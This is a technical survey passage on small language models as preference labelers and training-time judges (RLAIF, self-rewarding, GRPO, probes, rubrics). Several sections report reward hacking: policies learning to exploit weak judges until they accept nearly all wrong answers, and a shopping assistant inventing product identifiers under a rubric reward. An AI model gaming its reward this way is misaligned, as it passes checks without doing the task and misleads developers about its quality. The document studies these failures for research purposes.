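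These gains depended on controlling answer length. The model preferred longer answers, and in the original method the answers grew longer with every round. Both 8B versions therefore use the shortest answer graded near the top as the preferred one and the longest answer graded near the bottom as the rejected one. The average answer stayed at about 2,000 characters.

Meta had already trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to follow instructions, so it was also a very different starting point from the base LLaMA-7B of 2023. The grading examples drew on human rankings. GPT-4 Turbo judged the benchmark, so the result doesn't show how much people would have noticed the improvement.

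### When judging is easier than writing

Self-rewarding seems to create quality out of nothing, but it only has to make the model's better answers more common. This is possible if the model can recognize a better answer more reliably than it can produce one. Researchers call the available improvement the generation–verification gap. One way to write it is

$$G=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_s}[u(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u(x,y)]$$

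where $u$ is the true quality of an answer, $\pi$ is the model's ordinary distribution of answers, and $\pi_s$ is the distribution after the model has kept only the answers it scores highest. If the scores are random, $G$ is zero. If the model tends to prefer worse answers, as LLaMA-7B did on harmlessness, $G$ is negative and further rounds make things worse.

Yang and colleagues modeled labeling errors with a bell curve. Suppose answer quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the labeler's error has a standard deviation of 5, about what LLaMA-7B's helpfulness labels implied. Picking the better-looking of two answers then improves average quality by only 0.11. In the 8B experiment, the model wrote seven answers per prompt and graded each 11 times. If the errors in the 11 grades were independent, averaging the grades would cut the error's standard deviation from 5 to 1.5, and picking the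 best-looking of the seven answers would improve average quality by 0.75. Repeated grading can therefore make a poor labeler useful, though it takes 77 gradings per prompt.

The errors are not fully independent, though. A model that misunderstands a question will probably misjudge the answer every time, and Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts when they repeated a query. In early tests for the 8B experiment, using more than 11 grades per answer did not bring the average closer to human judgments, as one would expect once most of the remaining error is shared.

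The gap also depends on the task. Yuan and colleagues' 70B model improved in most categories of AlpacaEval but not in mathematics or logical reasoning, and they concluded that training mainly helped it use knowledge it already had. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the same weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of whole answers. Checking a proof often takes most of the ability needed to write it. A clear explanation is easier to recognize than to write, so small models have more to gain on explanations.

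### Pairs whose order is known in advance

Developers can also create preference labels without having a model judge the answers. Yang and colleagues used opposed prompts, and Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3's 8B model to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's answers to those of the 1.5B version.

Geng and colleagues labeled pairs of answers by always preferring the one from the larger model, and this worked about as well as having GPT-4o label them. GPT-4o preferred the larger 3B model's answer in 80.5 percent of the pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average benchmark score of 62.9, against 63.4 for the size rule. On OLMo 2 7B, another open model, the size rule raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, about as much as the developers' own preference data did.

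Geng and colleagues ran a small experiment that shows how a model can learn from answers worse than its own. They took Llama 3.2 3B, which wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer, and trained it on answers with only two or three.

| Training | Headings per answer afterward |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
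| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings in both answers | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model toward the examples, while DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the two writers, far past anything in the data. That is useful when the difference is quality. The result of 81 headings is also a warning that DPO will push just as hard on any other consistent difference, such as length or formatting.

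Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. The student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher are each a direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, and a model is more accurate the closer its direction is to the correct one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of their angles to the correct direction, where 1 is perfect. Training moves the student toward the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one, and it helps if

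$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle$$

Here $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the errors in the three directions, meaning the parts that point away from the correct direction. The left side is the useful signal. The right side is large when the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors.

Suppose the student is 80 percent accurate ($\alpha_0=0.8$) and the teachers are 67 and 60 percent accurate ($\alpha_c=0.5$, $\alpha_r=0.3$). The left side is 0.2 × 0.36, or 0.072. If the errors point in unrelated directions, the right side typically has a magnitude of around 0.06 with 100 dimensions, so training could easily fail. With 10,000 dimensions it is around 0.006, so two teachers that are both worse than the student will almost certainly improve it. Language models have billions of parameters, but many models were trained on similar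 text and may share errors, which would weaken the argument.

The method also has limits in practice. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o grade samples of their answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between the two models' average grades grew to about 0.55, then leveled off. Pairs that included answers from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than the policy, improved the policy less. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the policy worse, perhaps because both answers were better than what the policy could write and DPO made both less likely.

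Training the policy to prefer the 3B model's answers also helped more than SFT on the 72B model's answers. Sharma and colleagues found that imitating a strong model was at least as good as feedback, but the Tülu policy had less to gain from imitation because it had already gone through SFT on human-written and GPT-4o answers.

### Conditions for success

Yang and colleagues asked an untuned base model, LLaMA-7B, a single time which answer was better and trained on the reply. In these experiments, by contrast, the small labelers had learned about quality from instruction tuning or from human preferences, and in Geng and colleagues' work the identity of the writer supplied the label. A labeler's size matters less than whether it has some such source of information about the task.

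The labels could also be quite inaccurate, as long as the errors averaged out or had little effect. PaLM 2 XS's errors depended heavily on answer order, so querying it with both orders and training a reward model on the labels could average them out. OPT-125M's errors fell mostly on pairs where the choice made little difference. Self-rewarding used the highest and lowest of several grades, and delta learning used writers of clearly different ability, so even a crude ordering was usually right. None of this would correct a labeler that consistently preferred harmful answers or wrong solutions.

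In these studies, the policies were already competent, and the gains were mostly in helpfulness, coverage and style. Delta learning did improve mathematics scores, but it didn't use a small model to check the mathematics. Only Lee and colleagues' study relied mainly on people to evaluate the trained policies. The others relied largely on model judges or benchmarks, and model judges could share the labeler's preferences.

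Developers can test some of this before training by comparing a labeler's choices with human labels on about 400 pairs from the intended task. The margin of error is about five points, which is small enough to distinguish PaLM 2 XS's 62.7 percent agreement from chance and to catch a labeler that is reliably wrong. Reading the disagreements would then show whether they are mostly close calls, as they were for OPT-125M, or follow a pattern that training would amplify.

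## Small judges that score answers during training

Standard RLAIF uses the labeler only before reinforcement learning begins. A developer can instead drop the reward model and use the labeler as a judge that scores every answer the policy generates during training.

Scoring answers during training takes more compute than labeling pairs, because a judge has to process every answer in every training step, while a labeler processes each pair only once or twice. Even a very large labeler may therefore be practical. A judge's mistakes are also riskier. The policy learns to write more of whatever scores well, including answers that score well by mistake, whereas a labeler's mistakes are limited to a fixed set of pairs.

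### Direct RLAIF

Lee and colleagues call their version direct RLAIF. The prompt asks the judge to rate one answer from 1 to 10. The researchers look up the probability of each of the ten scores, rescale these so that they add up to 1, and take the weighted mean:

$$s(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y)$$

They then convert the result to a range from −1 to 1 and use it as the reward.

Suppose the judge gives one summary a 6 with probability 0.2, a 7 with 0.5 and an 8 with 0.3. The weighted mean is 7.1, which converts linearly to a reward of 0.36. If the probabilities of 6 and 8 are swapped for a second summary, its mean is 6.9 and its reward 0.31. A judge that reported only its most likely score would give both summaries a 7 and lose this small difference.

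Direct RLAIF also avoids the problem of a reward model becoming outdated as the policy's answers grow less like the reward model's training data. Developers can retrain the reward model on fresh answers, but this takes time. Direct RLAIF instead scores answers with a general-purpose language model, which was never fitted to the policy's early answers.

Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 XS as both judge and policy in direct RLAIF, where the judge scores answers during training. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the SFT model's 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a policy trained with a reward model that learned from PaLM 2 XS's labels on pairs of summaries. People preferred the direct RLAIF policy's summaries to the reward-model policy's 60 percent of the time. After a correction for length, the direct RLAIF policy's win rates were 65 percent against the SFT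 model and 56 percent against the reward-model policy. In helpful dialogue, where the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, people preferred the trained policy's answers 66 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for a policy whose reward model was trained on labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L.

Lee and colleagues suggest that some information about the judge's preferences is lost when a reward model has to learn them, and that the reward model's outdated training data also mattered. Position bias is a third possible explanation, because more than half of PaLM 2 XS's verdicts on pairs depended on the order of the answers, and a judge that reads one answer at a time can't have this bias. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

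### How training finds a judge's mistakes

A live judge can still be wrong, and training makes its errors more common. Suppose 2 percent of a policy's first answers contain a mistake that the judge overlooks, and that it scores these answers at 1.0 and all others at 0.6. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the flawed answers by $e^{0.4/0.05}$, or about 3,000, so they would make up 98 percent of its output. If the same judge had labeled pairs in advance, only about 4 percent of the pairs would have contained such an answer, and a reward model trained on them might not have learned the error well, whereas a live judge repeats the error every time the policy produces such an answer.

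In over-optimization, the classic form of this problem, quality rises at first and then falls while the reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2023 with learned reward models of different sizes. Larger reward models led to less over-optimization, but the amount was about the same for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested reinforcement learning with small prompted judges. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Before reinforcement learning, they solved 33 and 61 percent of 200 held-out problems, respectively. Wang tested 12 combinations of these policies with eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge was given a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and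 asked whether the solution's final answer was right. Its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" determined the reward.

Training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common algorithm for this purpose. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, here eight, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

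Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards within the group. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Only reward differences within the group affect this, so if the judge gives all eight answers the same score, the scores provide no training signal.

For each combination, Wang set a threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80 percent of right answers, then tracked how many wrong answers passed it. These are the results for the 0.5B policy, which started with 33 percent accuracy.

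| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |

No judge made either policy clearly better at mathematics. The largest average gain in held-out accuracy, at any point in any of the 12 combinations, was under 4 percentage points, about the size of the sampling error. With the smallest judges, the 0.5B policy lost most of its ability. By the end of training, the Qwen2.5 1.5B judge accepted 99 percent of wrong answers, so a right answer was at most one percentage point more likely to be accepted than a wrong one.

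The wrong answers that received high rewards were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The Qwen2.5 7B judge gave this solution a reward of 0.82 out of 1.

To check whether the training method was at fault, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers in place of the judges' scores. The 1.5B policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it had not improved before. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Its failure to improve with the judges is therefore weak evidence against them, but its collapse under the weakest judges is still evidence that those judges were harmful.

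A developer could easily have missed the problem, because accuracy on the answers written during training rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. With the 1.5B policy and the 3B Qwen judge, accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 23 percentage points in 50 steps. When Wang had the same policy always pick its most likely next token, the gain was only 3.5 points and could have been chance. The policy had mostly learned to give its usual answer more consistently. Checking the judge's verdicts on new answers would have been more informative. With a hundred answers known to be wrong, a developer can estimate the percentage the judge accepts, to within about ten points.

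### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

A judge may be safe from exploitation because it is good at judging, or because it is much stronger than the policy it scores. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained policies against a weaker judge and concluded that exploitation gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang chose combinations of judge and policy for which the two explanations predict different results.

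In one comparison, a 3B judge scored the 0.5B policy and a 7B judge scored the 1.5B policy. The 3B judge had about six times as many parameters as its policy, and the 7B judge about five times as many. If relative size is what keeps a judge reliable, the 3B judge should have stayed reliable at least as long. Wang measured how long it took for the share of wrong answers each judge rejected to fall to half its original level. This took about 26 steps for the 3B judge and about 90 for the 7B judge. A second comparison pointed the same way.

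Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones also tended to accept fewer wrong answers by the end, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations. Within each of the three families with two or more sizes, the larger judge did better. But size did not reliably predict performance across families. By the end, the 7B Qwen judge accepted 47 percent of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers, while the 7B OLMo judge accepted 89 percent.

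The evidence against the gap explanation is suggestive rather than conclusive. With only 12 combinations and two to four runs of each, Wang couldn't statistically separate a judge's ability from its lead over the policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it could solve about as many of the problems as the policy could, so the experiment barely covers the situation Kenton and colleagues studied. Unlike Lee and colleagues, Wang used no KL penalty, and the judges answered without reasoning first.

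### A larger judge on mathematics

Some prompted judges can handle mathematics. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7B Qwen3 policy for 100 steps on harder problems and varied only the source of the reward. One judge was an ordinary 27B Qwen model whose reward came from its probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect", much as in direct RLAIF. Another was a model of about the same size that their company, FuturixAI, had adapted to give better probabilities. Neither judge had access to the correct answers.

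| Source of the reward | Policy's accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary 27B judge | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% |
| Correct answers | 76.9% |

The random reward serves as a control because Qwen models have sometimes improved at mathematics regardless of the reward, but here it had almost no effect. The company ran each reward only once, and it was testing its own product, but it had no reason to exaggerate the ordinary judge's success. Training with that judge produced about 70 percent of the gain from training with correct answers, and the share of answers the judge accepted didn't outpace the policy's real accuracy.

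Even a judge of this size became less useful when most answers were wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy only on problems that the base model usually failed, using FuturixAI's judge and partial credit for good steps. On average, the judge estimated a 28 percent chance that an answer was correct, but only 17 percent were. The policy gained 1.9 points on MATH500, compared with 3.1 when it trained on the correct answers to the same problems. The researchers had adjusted the judge's probabilities using answers to problems of mixed difficulty, and this adjustment didn't carry over to the harder problems.

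### Splitting the judgment into a rubric

Many tasks have no single correct answer but do have features that a good answer should include. A rubric lists these as separate criteria, each with a weight. The judge checks one criterion at a time, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $p_j$ is either the judge's probability that the answer meets it or a binary score of 1 or 0. With weights of 3, 3 and 1 and probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the reward is 4.1/7, or 0.59.

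A rubric replaces an overall verdict with narrower checks, which are easier to make, and averaging their scores cancels some of the errors. If a judge's errors on eight equally weighted criteria are independent, the random error in the average is a little over a third as large as on one criterion. Averaging doesn't help if the judge is too generous on all eight. Rubrics also take more work, because every answer needs a separate check for each criterion.

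### Reading a small model's verdict from the inside

This cost led Xie, Zhao and colleagues to test Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They used science questions from RaR-Science, a dataset Gunjal, Wang and colleagues built for *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). Each question has its own rubric, with an average of about 7.5 criteria in the sample. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference.

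Xie and colleagues obtained verdicts in three ways. They had the judge write its verdict, compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No", or used a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state after the last token of the prompt. A probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in that state, like the scoring layer of a reward model, but training changes only the weights in the sum and leaves the language model unchanged. Xie and colleagues trained the probe on GPT-4o's verdicts.

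The scores are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to the criteria an answer meets and those it doesn't. On a fixed set of answers, the 1.7B model scored 0.443 when it wrote its verdict, 0.449 with the Yes/No probabilities and 0.835 with a probe. The 8B model scored 0.609, 0.756 and 0.864. The small model evidently held much of the information needed for a good verdict but couldn't express it reliably. Llama 2 7B had the same problem when asked which of two answers was safer.

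Part of the probe's advantage came from training on GPT-4o's verdicts, which neither of the other methods used. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the whole 1.7B model on those verdicts, its own written verdicts improved to 0.708. A probe on the original model still did better, scoring 0.805 when trained on answers to only 100 questions.

They then trained a Qwen3 4B policy with GRPO in separate runs, each with a different judge, and fitted new probes for these runs. GPT-4o scored the finished policies against the rubrics.

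| Judge during training | Judge's accuracy on fixed answers | Policy's final rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Training with the 1.7B probe produced the best policy. The probe spent 2.3 hours judging, compared with 25 hours for the 8B model, which wrote out its verdicts. GPT-4o's labels for the probe cost about $2.43. The whole training run was only about a fifth shorter, because much of the judging ran in parallel with other work.

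Training with the most accurate judge produced the worst policy. Xie and colleagues suggest that this happened because the larger probes gave many of the policy's answers scores close to the maximum. GRPO learns only from differences between the scores of answers in the same group, so it would have had little to learn from. The rewards they recorded fit this explanation, but they didn't confirm it by, for example, spreading out the 8B probe's scores and training again.

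The comparison with written verdicts also gives the probe an advantage, because the probe was trained to predict GPT-4o's verdicts and GPT-4o then scored the policies. Two other checks suggest that the probe-trained policy did improve on the untrained model. Members of the research team, who didn't know which model had written which answer, preferred the probe-trained policy in 72 of 100 comparisons. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, rose from 33.5 to 38.8 percent. Neither check compared it with the policy trained on written verdicts.

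A probe may also need new labels for a new subject. A probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical rubrics, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medical rubrics.

### Putting the knowledge into the rubric

The wording of a criterion determines how much the judge has to know. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about why water expands when it freezes. One criterion could require a scientifically accurate explanation, which leaves the judge to decide what is accurate. Another could require the answer to explain the expansion by hydrogen bonding, which a judge can check by reading the answer, even if it knows no physics.

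Four judge models agreed more closely with a reference judge on criteria that did not rely on the judge's own knowledge. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.72 on these criteria and 0.61 on criteria that did rely on it, though the 0.61 is based on only 59 verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, rewrote vague questions so they could write precise criteria for them. They then trained a 32B policy with each of three judges, keeping everything else the same.

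| Judge during training | Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

Arena-Hard tests chatbot answers and PLawBench tests legal reasoning. All three judges improved the policy, by amounts too similar to rank them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three judges, also graded the finished policies. It might have favored the policy trained on its own verdicts, but that policy did no better than the others. The smallest judge had 32 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that a 7B judge would do as well.

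A badly chosen criterion can be useless with any judge. When a language model narrowed a question about safe testosterone levels without guidance, the narrowed question required a figure from a particular medical guideline. All four sample answers failed all six criteria, so GRPO would have no difference in scores to learn from. With a question built around a realistic case, 10 of 13 criteria distinguished between the answers.

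Policies can also exploit what a rubric leaves out. Zhang and colleagues used the 235B judge to train a shopping assistant with criteria written for each request. The assistant's average helpfulness score rose from 54.8 to 69.7, but the rate of invented product identifiers rose from 11.3 to 29.5 percent, and that of repeated recommendations from 2.8 to 13.2 percent. Adding five general rules against such faults lowered the rates to 7.7 and 1.6 percent and reduced helpfulness by less than a point. Even a judge that applied the original criteria perfectly would not have penalized these faults, because the criteria didn't cover them.

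### An 8B judge that was too generous

*RANGER* (Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on both sides of the range between 8 and 32 billion parameters. The policy was a small network, not a language model, that searches a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things. The network starts at one point and follows links to collect evidence for a statement. The judge then gives the network a score of 1 if the evidence supports the statement, 0.5 if it is relevant but incomplete, and 0 otherwise.

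This requires the judge to distinguish evidence from association. Suppose the statement is that G. H. Hardy was Srinivasa Ramanujan's academic advisor. A path can lead from Ramanujan to the Hardy–Ramanujan formula and then to Hardy, who studied it. This path connects the two men but doesn't show that Hardy was Ramanujan's advisor.

To test the trained policies, the researchers had a language model answer 150 questions using the evidence each policy found. An untrained, conventional search method scored 0.673, and the policy trained with a 24B judge scored 0.697. The policy trained with an 8B judge did substantially worse than the 24B judge's policy and scored below the conventional method. Training with a 128B judge was only marginally better than training with the 24B one.

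The 8B judge also gave the highest rewards during training, and the 128B judge gave the lowest. Mikhaylov and colleagues think the 8B judge more often mistook irrelevant paths for evidence, which the policy could then exploit. The policy trained with the 24B judge beat the conventional method by fewer than four questions out of 150, so the ranking of those two is uncertain. The contrast between the 8B judge's high rewards and its policy's poor results is more informative, and it resembles what happened with Wang's smallest judges.

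### Why the effect of size varies

Some of these results seem to conflict only because they cover different sizes. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between 32B and 235B, and Mikhaylov and colleagues found little difference between 24B and 128B. The large drop came between 24B and 8B. A judge may need a certain level of ability for a given task, beyond which more parameters add little. Wang's results suggest that this level doesn't correspond to a fixed size, since judges of 7 and 8 billion parameters from different families performed very differently on the same task.

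The level also depends on how much the judge has to work out. It has to redo the addition to catch the mistake about Randy's pictures, but it only has to read an answer to check whether it mentions hydrogen bonding. With a good rubric, whoever writes the criteria does the difficult part of the judgment. In *QUBRIC*, that was a 235B model with access to answers from several strong models. The ready-made rubrics in RaR-Science similarly helped Xie and colleagues' small probe, which was also trained on GPT-4o's verdicts.

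Accuracy on a fixed set of answers also doesn't show whether a judge will work for training, because GRPO needs a judge that gives different scores to better and worse answers to the same prompt. A judge can fail to do this by accepting nearly every answer, as Wang's smallest judges did, or by giving nearly all answers top scores, as the 8B probe may have done. Larger prompted judges are usually stricter, which helps them separate better answers from worse ones. Probes on larger models seem to have given more uniform scores, which would explain why the effect of size was reversed for probes.

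PaLM 2 XS's success in scoring summaries during training fits this account. It had to recognize a fuller or clearer summary rather than find a hidden error, and the weighted mean let its scores reflect small differences between summaries. The KL penalty also limited how far the policy could move from its starting point to exploit the judge's mistakes.
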